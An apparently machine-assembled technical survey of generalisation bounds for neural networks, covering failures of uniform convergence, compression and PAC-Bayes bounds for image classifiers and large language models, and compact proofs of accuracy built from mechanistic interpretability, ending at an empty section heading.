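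Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the gap, although some norm-based ones failed for small, shallow networks. But many measures were wrong for most changes in depth, and only a few based on PAC-Bayes did better. Width was hard to test because changing it barely affected the gap. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the random variation between runs.

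The two studies aren't directly comparable, because most of the networks Jiang and colleagues trained used dropout and those in the later study didn't. Requiring a measure to be right after every change is also a harsh standard, but it is the relevant one for someone judging a particular network. Even a measure that ranked networks perfectly wouldn't give that person an error rate.

The path norm, one of the better measures in the table, depends heavily on details of training. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing. With one common optimiser, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With another optimiser at the same learning rate, it was about a million times smaller and no longer changed in a consistent direction. Reducing that optimiser's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 brought it back to 100,000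 or more. The test error hardly changed. A standard PAC-Bayes measure was more stable, but it was almost the same for MNIST, the clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, on which the networks have very different error rates.

### Why no measure can be tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues proved that some of these failures are unavoidable in *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* (2024). They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data source. If a hypothesis class has a large VC dimension d and the training set has at most d/2 examples, no estimate calculated only from the class, the training data and the learned function can be uniformly tight. Any such estimate will be wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points roughly half the time for many combinations of algorithm and data source.

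The argument compares two situations. Both start with d points that the class can label in every possible way. The true labels are chosen at random, and n = d/2 training examples are drawn from the points. In the first situation, the algorithm outputs the true labelling, so its true error is zero. In the second, it outputs a random labelling that fits the training data, so its true error is at least about 25%, as in the example of the students' birthdays. In both, anyone calculating a bound has a training set and a random-looking function that fits it perfectly, so the calculation must give the same answer. That answer must be wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of the two situations.

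Using the learning algorithm in the calculation helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm does well on part of a sufficiently rich class, its error can't be estimated accurately for every data source. One of their examples has 11 labels and a class in which any two functions disagree on 10/11 of the inputs, so a learned function is either perfect or wrong about 91% of the time. For algorithms that favour part of this class, there are data sources for which any estimate is off by 45 points with a probability above 40%, which is only slightly better than choosing between the two possible error rates at random and being wrong half the time.

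The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't apply to a held-out test, which uses extra data. It also allows data sources in which labels have nothing to do with images, and a bank doesn't need a bound that is tight for those. Most importantly, a bound can always be valid without always being tight. If it is 5% for the bank's network, the bank has a guarantee of 5%, however loose the bound is for other networks. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that people may reasonably consider uniform tightness unimportant for this reason. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound state the data sources or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight.

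### Analysing a simpler surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still do much of the work if we apply it to a simpler substitute for the trained model. For a trained model h and a surrogate Q, the average generalisation gap of h is the sum of three averages:

(true error of h − true error of Q) + (true error of Q − training error of Q) + (training error of Q − training error of h)

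Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term. The surrogate may make more training errors than h, as long as its own gap is easier to control.

They demonstrate this on a problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. Each input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of them are 1. The learned classifier gives the wrong label only when a string is not in the training set but its opposite (the string with every bit flipped) is. With 100 bits and 10,000 training examples, a new input almost never meets this condition. But the classifier is wrong on nearly all the opposites of the training strings, so uniform convergence fails as before.

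The surrogate averages over the classifiers that result from replacing the first k bits of every training example with random bits. The average true error stays the same, but the surrogate no longer stores enough detail to be reliably wrong about the opposites. The resulting bound on the original classifier's average gap is about 14% with k = 20 and 0.013% with k = 30.

This answers the claim that uniform convergence is useless in such cases, but someone has to find a suitable surrogate and bound the other two terms. In the linear example with signal and noise, setting the noise weights to zero gives an obvious surrogate. One must then show that the noise rarely changes a decision on new data, and uniform convergence can't show that. Negrea and colleagues also analyse linear regression, where the surrogate is the model that training would have produced without any noise in the labels. Neither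 example is a neural network trained on real data.

### Bounding only the harmful direction

The model also does worse on the bad datasets than on new data. Users worry about the opposite case, where a model does well in training and then fails. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument doesn't apply to a one-sided bound, which limits only how far the true error can exceed the training error.

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) explains that a small one-sided bound always exists when the algorithm generalises well. For example, if every function in the class has a true error of at most 0.004%, no true error can exceed a training error by more than 0.004%. But it is difficult to prove such a bound without already knowing the true error. Existing proof techniques generally bound the gap between the two errors in both directions, and Nagarajan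 and Kolter show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually state in one direction, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

### Considering only models that fit the data

Zhou and colleagues propose a more specific restriction. When training always reaches zero error, the bound needs to cover only functions with zero training error. This excludes the troublesome comparison, because the classifier trained on the original data has 100% error on the reversed data.

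One test of the idea uses linear regression with a few useful inputs and a huge number of junk inputs. Many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, including its noise, and training selects the one with the smallest norm. Its squared error on new data approaches σ², the variance of the label noise, which is the lowest error any model can achieve.

Ordinary uniform convergence can't show this. Over all weights with a norm no larger than the trained model's, the largest gap between training and test error grows without limit as the training set grows. Even if the class contains only models that training would typically produce, the bound is still at least 3σ². To see why, suppose there are no useful inputs. Reversing the junk inputs reverses every prediction, so a model that fitted the label y now predicts −y and is off by 2y. Its average squared error is then 4σ² instead of σ², a difference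 of 3σ².

The result is exact when restricted to models with zero training error. Among those whose norm is at most α times the smallest possible, the worst true error approaches α²σ². A model whose norm is 10% larger than necessary therefore has an error at most 21% above the best achievable. Both conditions are needed, because some models with a small norm don't generalise, and nor do some models that fit the data.

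This works only if the constants are almost perfect. An earlier general theorem implied a similar bound, but with a factor of 200,000 times the cube of ln n. The UBC lecture slides *Does any of this stuff even work?* (2022) extend the exact result to linear regression with normally distributed inputs in general. They describe the proof as very specific to such inputs and fairly specific to linear models, so it doesn't provide a bound for a neural network.

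### Favouring simple functions

Another option is nonuniform learning, in which we divide a large class into smaller classes before seeing the data and give each a share of the acceptable risk δ. The bound then depends on which smaller class contains the trained function. For example, the bank could allow both linear rules and large networks, and reserve half of δ for the linear rules. If training produces a linear rule, the bound for a million past applicants is still about 3.8 percentage points, because halving δ barely changes the logarithm. The bound may be vacuous if training produces a complicated network.

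The random-label experiments don't rule out this kind of bound, because it depends on the trained function. The theorem of Gastpar and colleagues doesn't rule it out either. Their proof uses random labellings, almost all of which are complicated, so the bound can be loose for those and still be tight for simple ones. Nagarajan and Kolter's examples are more of a problem, because the trained function there has stored the noise from every training example and so isn't simple. The approach works only if training selects functions that are simple by a standard fixed in advance.

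Zhang and Louis report encouraging evidence for one such standard, the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. This probability is higher when simple functions can fit the data. The resulting bound was not vacuous for the clothing pictures, and it rose smoothly as they corrupted more of the labels. It also ranked MNIST, the clothing pictures and CIFAR-10 in the right order of difficulty and followed the decline in error as the training set grew. However, the calculation ignores how the network was trained, so it can't reflect any benefit from the optimiser or from features that the network learns. Strictly, the bound covers a function drawn at random from those that fit the data. Applying it to an ordinary trained network assumes that training is similar to drawing a function this way.

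### The dispute over classical theory

Researchers still disagree about whether these results end the classical approach. Lawrence Chan's *Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 review of "There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning" by Simon and colleagues, describes pessimism about such theory among AI developers, academics and independent safety researchers. Chan argues that the random-label experiments badly damaged the attempt to explain deep learning with classical bounds, and that Nagarajan and Kolter's paper effectively ended it.

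One commenter objected that nonuniform learning and PAC-Bayes were already in a standard textbook in 2014, and that neither conflicts with the random-label experiments. On this view, the experiments only showed that theorists had been using the wrong measure of simplicity. The objection seems right about the random labels, but it doesn't address Nagarajan and Kolter's result, which also covers bounds that differ from function to function.

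Other commenters pointed to singular learning theory, which studies how much of the space of possible weights each function occupies. Simple functions tend to occupy more of it, which might explain why training finds them. But researchers sympathetic to the theory replied that it describes Bayesian learning, which uses the data to update the probability of every possible network, and that nobody has fully connected this to the gradual weight changes of ordinary training.

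Chan later became more optimistic about mean-field theory, which describes very wide networks whose internal features still change during training. That theory and related work by Greg Yang led to a practical method for choosing a learning rate on a small network and reusing it on a much larger one. Chan still thinks the two negative results damage the older approach. The newer theories mostly address other questions, and the learning-rate method doesn't bound a network's error on new data.

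## Getting a generalisation bound that is not vacuous

A bound on the generalisation gap can be informative for a large network if the trained network takes few bits to describe compared with the number of training examples. These compression bounds are the extreme case of nonuniform learning, in which every possible model, not just every class of models, gets its own share of the acceptable risk δ before training. Researchers have computed non-vacuous compression bounds for image classifiers and for language models with up to 70 billion weights. But most of these bounds apply to a compressed version of the network, and all are much looser than a test on fresh data.

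### Counting bits

Give every model h a share P(h) of δ, with shares that add up to at most 1. For any one model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by ε or more to exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δP(h) and solving for ε gives each model its own margin. By the union bound, the risks add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

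true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Statisticians call P the prior. One way to choose it is to describe every model by a string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. A model with a C-bit description can then have the share 2^−C, because shares of this kind never add up to more than 1. This gives

gap ≤ √( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) adds 2 ln C to the numerator because an ordinary computer file doesn't mark its own end. The added term hardly matters for a large model.

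The bank's linear rule with 11 inputs consists of 12 numbers, which take 192 bits at 16 bits each. With a million past applicants, the bound based on this bit count limits the gap to 0.8 percentage points at 95% confidence, while the bound based on the VC dimension limits it to 3.8.

A language model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes 1.12 trillion bits to describe. If it is trained on 15 trillion tokens and we count them as independent examples, the gap is at most √(1.12 × 0.693 / 30) ≈ 0.16 for any loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of next tokens that the model gets wrong.

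For models this large, the term with δ is negligible and the gap is about 0.59 × √(C/n). The gap reaches 100 points, which makes the bound vacuous, at about 2.9 bits per training example.

| Model | Bits | Examples | Bits per example | Gap at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule with 11 inputs | 192 | 1 million applicants | 0.0002 | 0.8 points |
| Image classifier with 1.7 million weights | 28 million | 50,000 images | 555 | 1,390 points |
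| Language model, counting tokens | 1.12 trillion | 15 trillion | 0.075 | 16 points |
| Language model, counting documents of 1,000 tokens | 1.12 trillion | 15 billion | 75 | 510 points |

We would have to compress the image classifier by a factor of about 190 to get a non-vacuous bound. The language model needs no compression if tokens count as examples, but tokens aren't independent.

### Why the prior has to come first

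Suppose the bank trains a network on 10,000 applicants and then invents a code in which that network has the one-bit name "0". The formula would give a gap of 1.4 points. It would give the same gap for a table that stores every training example and guesses on everything else, and for the table that figure would be wrong. The proof doesn't apply here because it limits the risk for each model with a margin fixed before the data are drawn, and this margin depends on the data.

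Anything chosen in advance, including the architecture, the file format and the random starting weights, adds no penalty to the bound. Searching for a good model adds none either, because the bound holds for every model at once. The prior may depend on some of the data, as long as the bound is computed using only the rest.

A good prior assigns high probability to the models that training is likely to find. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) applies this idea to the instructions that people write for a language model. The hypotheses are prompts for detecting hate speech, and the prior is the probability that a language model assigns to each prompt's wording after a short introduction to the task. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" takes 25 bits to encode under this prior, while a longer one that lists protected characteristics takes 120. The longer prompt had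 a lower training error, 8.7% against 13.1%, but with 160 examples its error bound was 95%, compared with 47% for the short one. Even the better bound is weak, since the short prompt's test error was 11.2%.

### Distributions over weights

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the single trained model with a distribution Q over models. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the standard version, which McAllester proved and Maurer tightened:

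average true error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

Both averages are over models drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same draws, and it measures how much Q differs from the prior P.

Suppose the prior gives equal probability to 2²⁰ models, so specifying one takes 20 bits. If 2¹⁰ of them fit the data equally well, Q can choose among those at random, which reduces the 20 bits to 10. For a neural network, Q is usually a normal distribution around the trained weights. If small changes to the weights barely affect the training error, Q can be wide, and the bound doesn't include bits for digits of the weights that make no difference.

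The drawback is that the bound covers a network with randomly drawn weights, not the one the bank trained. Wilson calls it a misconception that bounds in this family apply only to random networks, because the prior-weighted formula above covers a single model. But that model needs a finite description, so in practice someone has to round its weights.

### Tokens are not independent examples

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. It used whole documents as the examples because each token depends on the text before it. There are so few documents compared with weights that the bounds required extreme compression of the model. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues say that this compression is more than a hundredfold and severely impairs the model.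 The model with the best bound wrote ungrammatical text.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count individual tokens as data points. They take a fixed model's loss on each token and subtract the average loss it would have if that token were redrawn after the same context. Given the earlier text, the expected difference is zero. The differences therefore tend to cancel out, like winnings in a fair game, even when the stakes depend on earlier rounds. Their running total is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality gives it nearly the same margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent examples.

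The bound then limits the model's average loss on new next tokens drawn for contexts in the training text, and it doesn't cover new documents. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens, particularly at the start of a sentence, so copying the training text wouldn't be enough to get a low loss. They also estimated this loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. That is modest evidence, since almost any measure of quality improves with size in one family of models.

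Another way to get independent samples is to cut a fixed collection of text into short sequences and draw some at random. The bound then covers the rest of that collection.

### From a trained network to a number

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a form for the network that needs few trainable numbers. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, the change to a 1,000 × 1,000 table of weights is the product of a 1,000 × 4 table and a 4 × 1,000 table, which together have 8,000 entries instead of a million. Subspace training goes further and computes all the changes from a short list of numbers, using a fixed random projection.
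2. Train these numbers by any method.
3. Quantise them, which means rounding each one to one of a few levels.
4. Encode the result with a code that gives common levels shorter strings, and count the bits. The count has to include the values of the levels and any settings chosen by looking at the data.
5. Measure the training error of the decoded network and add the gap from the formula.

With 50,000 training images, guaranteeing a generalisation gap of at most 5 percentage points at 95% confidence leaves a budget of about 356 bits, or 45 bytes, for describing the network.

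Dziugaite and Roy started the modern work in 2017 with PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with random weights. According to Wilson, these were non-vacuous for handwritten digits with true labels and vacuous when the labels were random, the pattern expected of a good measure. In 2019, Wenda Zhou and colleagues instead based their bound on the length of a compressed network's code. By 2022, a team led by Lotfi had combined subspace training with quantisation and proved that, with at least 95% probability, a model with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks have an error of about 6% on that dataset, so the bound was within a factor of three.

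### Language models at full size

Because a training set has so many tokens, Lotfi and colleagues could skip the special training and use published models after quantisation. They measured loss in bits per token, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave the actual next token. This loss has no upper limit, so they capped it by smoothing, which mixes a small amount of uniform guessing into the model's probabilities. The error rate, the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is wrong, doesn't need smoothing.

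| Model | Tokens of text | Bits per token at most | Error rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 9 billion | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 9 billion | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 6.39 | 58.3% |

Uniform guessing would give about 15 bits and an error of 99.99%. The LLaMA2 models had 2 bits per weight. At that precision, the formula gives a gap of about 6 points for 7 billion weights and 20 points for 70 billion. The largest model fits the text best, but not by enough to offset its larger gap.

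Beating uniform guessing is an easy test. Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds for Markov chains, which are tables of how often each token follows the last few. The bound was 11.3 bits for a table of single-token frequencies and 10.5 bits for a table of pairs. Longer contexts made the tables too big and the bounds worse. GPT-2's bound of 7.6 bits is too low to come from such simple statistics alone, but the largest GPT-2 model's bound of 10.47 bits is hardly better than the one for the table of pairs.

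Finzi and colleagues improved the formula by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. Let 𝒞 be the description length in nats divided by the number of tokens (a nat is 1.44 bits), V the number of tokens in the vocabulary and Σ a measure of the variation. The allowance above the training loss is then

𝒞 ln V + Σ√𝒞 + √(2𝒞) + the loss from quantisation

Their example has 3 bits per weight, 20 training tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, so 𝒞 is about 1/9. The four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, which add up to about 1.8. For comparison, the training loss is around 2 nats, and random guessing gives a loss of about 11. The main improvement is in the first term, which would be about 2.5 nats with the older square-root formula.

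For the Pythia models, measured at 4 bits per weight, the bound improved as the models grew. This is consistent with the LLaMA2 results, because the amount of text grew in proportion to the size of the Pythia models, which kept 𝒞 constant, whereas all the LLaMA2 bounds used the same 1.2 trillion tokens. Many current models are trained on far more text per weight. For the model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 0.35 nats at 3 bits per weight, if Σ and the loss from quantisation stay the same.

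However, this bound covers a strange model. The best amount of smoothing is about 𝒞/(1 + 𝒞), which is 10% in the example. In text generated by that model, one token in ten would be drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.

### Sparse features, surrogates and reinforcement learning

Three papers from 2026 try to cover more useful models or more useful losses.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, leave the language model unchanged and count features of a sparse autoencoder. They replace one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, restrict it to a chosen pool of features, and measure how much the loss changes. The hypothesis class consists of all pools of that size. With 70,000 held-out sequences of 32 tokens, the bound is 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, compared with 15.62 and 17.97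 for uniform guessing. The loss is heavily smoothed by mixing the model's predictions equally with uniform guessing.

The link to sparsity is weak, because the pool for GPT-2 contains 24,399 of the autoencoder's 24,576 features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's formula adds a penalty for choosing the features in the pool. Naming the 177 features outside the pool would describe it equally well with a much smaller penalty, lowering the bound to about 9.3 bits. They concede that the model can be certified more tightly by applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to its loss on the held-out sequences. The margin would then be about 0.08 bits. They defend their bound as a structural explanation, but a pool with 99% of the features explains little about the model's structure.

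Bazinet and colleagues also bound the original network, by comparing it with a surrogate that is easier to certify:

true error of the network ≤ true error of the surrogate + how often the two disagree

Estimating the disagreement between the network and its surrogate takes fresh inputs but no labels. For a ResNet18 with a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10, the error bound at 99% confidence was 35% with a compressed surrogate and 28% with a PAC-Bayes surrogate. A norm-based bound for the same network was about 10²¹%.

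The sum counts many of the surrogate's mistakes twice. The compressed surrogate is wrong on 15% of images and the network on 6%, so they must disagree on at least 9%, and the bound couldn't be lower than 24% even with perfect estimates. The surrogates also did most of their learning before the part of training that adds to the bound. The compressed one started from a network trained on half of the data, and the other half contributed about 30 bytes and little or no improvement. Its certificate is therefore close to an ordinary test on data that the starting network hadn't used. The best bound, 17%, came from a surrogate trained on a random subset and tested on the remaining labelled examples, which is a held-out test.

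Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the share of tasks that a model gets right, which is closer to what users want. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives a reward when a program confirms the answer. They first trained a teacher from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights. They then trained a student, a much smaller update to the same base model, to imitate the teacher on answers that the student generated itself. The update consists of 16 numbers at each of 249 places, each rounded to one of five levels. They had tried ten different settings for the number of levels, so they counted 4 bits for that choice. The whole update took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, at most one kilobyte.

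The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Its guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The guarantees hold with 95% confidence for new problems from the same source. Training the small update directly, without a teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average.

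The bound leaves the base model out of its complexity term, which is valid only if the training problems did not influence that model. Some of these problems come from public collections such as MMLU and ARC, which may well have been in the base model's own training data. If they were, the prior depended on the data and the guarantee doesn't hold as stated.

### Comparison with a fresh test

The next table shows how far each bound is from the measured result, and what Hoeffding's inequality would give with fresh labelled data. The Hoeffding calculations use the same confidence level as the bound in question, except for the two language-model bounds at the top, where they use 95%. For those two, the calculations assume 10,000 tokens from separate documents, and the second also assumes 0.1% smoothing. For Bazinet and colleagues, the fresh data are the roughly 9,000 images in their unlabelled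 set, once labelled. For Zhu and colleagues, they are 4,096 new problems.

| Bound | Loss | Model covered | New data | Allowance in the bound | Allowance with a fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, LLaMA2 70B | Next-token error | Quantised | New next tokens in the same contexts | About 20 points | 1.2 points |
| Finzi and colleagues, worked example | Nats per token | Quantised and smoothed | New next tokens in the same contexts | 1.8 nats | 0.2 nats |
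| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, GPT-2 Small | Bits per token, smoothed | Original, with smoothed outputs | New sequences from the same collection | 7.5 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Bazinet and colleagues, compressed surrogate | Classification error | Original | New images | 29 points | 1.6 points |
| Zhu and colleagues | Task accuracy | Compressed student | New problems from the same source | 6–11 points | 1.9 points |

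A fresh test also covers the original model in every row, and new documents in the first two rows. Compression bounds let the developer use all the labelled data for training, but that advantage is small when data are plentiful. Zhu and colleagues had 456,285 mathematics problems, so setting aside 4,096 of them would have removed less than 1% of the training set and allowed them to certify the stronger teacher.

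### Do these bounds explain why deep learning works?

The better argument for compression bounds is scientific. Wilson argues that they already explain the behaviour that made deep learning look mysterious, and that researchers found it mysterious because they relied on the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. A compression bound penalises only the model that training found, while those measures penalise the whole class of models for being able to fit noise.

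In the random-label experiments, the labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images contain about 166,000 bits of information. For almost every such labelling, a network that reproduces all the labels takes at least that many bits to describe, even with the best possible compression. Its bound on the gap is therefore at least 107 percentage points, which is vacuous, as it should be. With the true labels, the same formula can certify a useful classifier.

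Wilson's remedy for overfitting is a soft preference for simple functions within a very flexible class. One example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty on each term that grows with the term's order. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one and uses the higher terms only when the data require them. In Wilson's experiments, a penalised polynomial of order 15 predicted at least as well as unpenalised polynomials of order 2 and 15, for every size of training set and all three target functions.

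Nagarajan and Kolter's examples are harder to address because the noise stored in the trained classifier can't be compressed. Compression bounds mostly avoid the problem by applying to a simpler model instead of the trained classifier.

A more basic objection is that the bounds show that a model is compressible but don't explain why training finds compressible models. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work. They estimated the information in a model from how quickly its loss fell during training, and found that it grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights. This suggests that larger models store less information per weight, but the argument doesn't explain why the loss curve has the shape it does.

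Wilson's partial answer, which resembles the one from singular learning theory, is that compressible functions fill much more of the space of possible weights than functions that overfit, especially in large networks. Wilson cites a study in which researchers drew random weights until they found a network that fitted the data, and that network generalised competitively with networks trained in the ordinary way. If this explanation is right, the training algorithm needs no special bias toward simple functions. Wilson calls it "a fascinating open question" why larger networks should have a stronger bias toward them.

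The bounds explain even less about the largest language models. The 16-point gap for 70 billion weights holds for every setting of those weights, compressible or not, because there are 13 training tokens for every bit needed to store them. It shows that the model was trained on more text than it can memorise, but it does not show that training favours simple functions.

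## Proving a model's accuracy from its mechanism, and estimating where proof fails

A compact proof uses an explanation of how a trained network works to prove a lower limit on the network's accuracy, in far fewer steps than running the network on every input. It requires a correct account of the network's mechanism, whereas a compression bound requires only a short description of the network. Each unexplained part weakens the proof, and the weaknesses compound so fast that the bound can be vacuous even for a small network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore wants to estimate the effect of the unexplained parts instead of bounding it. In 2026, ARC's estimates were more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of computation, but only on wide networks with random weights.

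### From an explanation to a bound

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) builds each proof from a program and a theorem. The program computes a number from a network's weights. The theorem is that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a network completes the proof for that network. A mistaken explanation of how the network works can't produce a false guarantee, because it only lowers the number the program returns, possibly to zero.

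The explanation gets two grades, one for how many operations the program needs and one for how close its bound comes to the true accuracy. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation, while stating that the accuracy is at least 0% takes none. Running a perfect network on half of the inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50%. An explanation counts as understanding only if it proves a tighter bound than this method does with the same number of operations. The measure includes the time it takes to check the proof, but not the time researchers spend finding the explanation.

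### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer, a single attention head and different random starting weights, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so they could check every one and found an average accuracy of 99.92%. Gross told Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that this check takes about a minute and a half. For 20 numbers instead of four, it would take roughly as long as training GPT-4.

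The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.44 each time the number rises by one. It then copies what it attends to, so each number's score rises in proportion to its share of the attention. The hardest sequences contain one maximum and three copies of the next number down, such as 50, 49, 49, 49. Here the 50 gets 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53%, of the attention and the three 49s share the other 47%, so the network should answer 50. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such numbers.

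The simplest compact proof uses little of this. The head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push it further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. It is therefore enough to check sequences made up of the maximum, the last number and at most one other number, in the worst possible order. This is called the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. It guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3% and takes 2²⁵ operations, enough for an exhaustive check to cover only about four sequences.

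Sub-cubic proofs use the rest of the explanation. Numbers far below the maximum get little attention, so the program treats them as one group and assumes the network copies whichever of them would do the most harm. It also bounds each of the network's paths separately. Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants, some of which appear in the table.

| Proof | Accuracy is at least | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
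|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without separating averages | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path | 63.3% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| The same, with a cruder error bound | 0.0003% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation were right. Without any explanation, they would have to look up 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences, or 2³⁰ scores in total.

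Separating averages doubles the bound. To see why, suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the last number. One part rises from 0 to 100 as that number grows, and the other falls from 0 to −100, so the sum is always 0. A program that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 − 100 = −100. If it first moves the average of one part into the other, it gets 0.

The last two rows differ only in how they treat the direct path, a connection that bypasses the attention head. This path hardly affects the answers, so the program replaces it with a simple approximation and bounds the remainder. A fairly careful bound on the remainder gives a guarantee of 63.3%. If the bound uses only the singular values, which measure how far a table of weights stretches vectors in different directions, the guarantee covers about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

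The quality of the explanation affects how tight the bound is, even among proofs of the same length. Some of the sub-cubic proofs assume that attention depends on a single pattern, the size of each number, and these proofs tended to give tighter bounds for networks in which that pattern was more dominant.

A test on 10,000 random sequences estimates such a network's average accuracy with a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points, so a compact proof isn't needed for that. Gross told Filan he wanted one for two other reasons. A proof also covers inputs too rare for a sample to include, and it could provide a score for AI systems that write explanations of other networks, since they couldn't raise the score with an explanation that merely sounds right. The same program can give more weight to dangerous cases, though Gross warned that the bound might then be much worse.

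### Why unexplained errors compound

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four tables of weights. In the product, the pattern that gives larger numbers more attention has a singular value of about 7,800, and the next largest is about 13. Keeping only the main pattern of each table and bounding the effect of the leftovers would save time. The leftovers look random and mostly cancel out when multiplied together, but a proof that skips the multiplication must cover the worst way they could combine. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was trivial.

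For example, suppose every entry in the four tables is +1 or −1 at random, and each multiplication adds up 32 products, as it does in these networks. A sum of 32 random signs typically has a size of about √32, or 5.7, but it could be as large as 32. After three multiplications, a typical entry has a size of about 181, and the largest possible entry is 32,768. A proof that uses only the sizes of the entries can't give a bound below 32,768, which is about 181 times the typical size. If each multiplication added up 4,096 products, the bound would be about 262,000 times the typical size.

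The product of the layers' spectral norms is often far too large because it also assumes the worst combination at every step.

For the attention scores, the program can multiply the tables, which is feasible even in large networks. It can't do this when there are non-linear units between the tables, because the result then depends on which units are on for each input. Gross considers these units the hardest part of a network to compress. Developers also can't delete everything that looks like noise, because another part of the network may depend on it. Random vectors in a large set are almost always nearly perpendicular, but even showing this for a given set seems to require comparing every pair. When Filan interviewed him in 2025, Gross was advising work on fine-tuning networks to contain less noise.

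### Modular addition

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked on the non-linear part directly in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They trained one-layer transformers to compute (a + b) mod 59, the remainder after dividing a + b by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks place each number at an angle on a circle, and that a layer of 512 ReLUs doubles an angle. But they had shown this only by running that layer on every input.

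Yip and colleagues found that each ReLU has its own angle φ, and that its output weights use almost exactly 2φ. Adding up all the ReLUs therefore approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over the whole circle, c is a possible answer, and k sets how fast the angle turns as the numbers increase. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b, which is the correct answer. Each ReLU contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve.

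This explanation lets us bound the error for all inputs at once. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so within each rectangle the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from φ. Adding up these differences takes one pass over the ReLUs and gives the same answer for every a, b and c. For the four frequencies in the main network, the bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, while the true error was between 0.03 and 0.05. A bound below 1 is non-vacuous here. The bound is 11 to 16 times the true error, partly because it ignores the partial cancellation of errors in neighbouring rectangles. It covers only the error of this calculation, not the accuracy of the whole network.

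### Combining permutations

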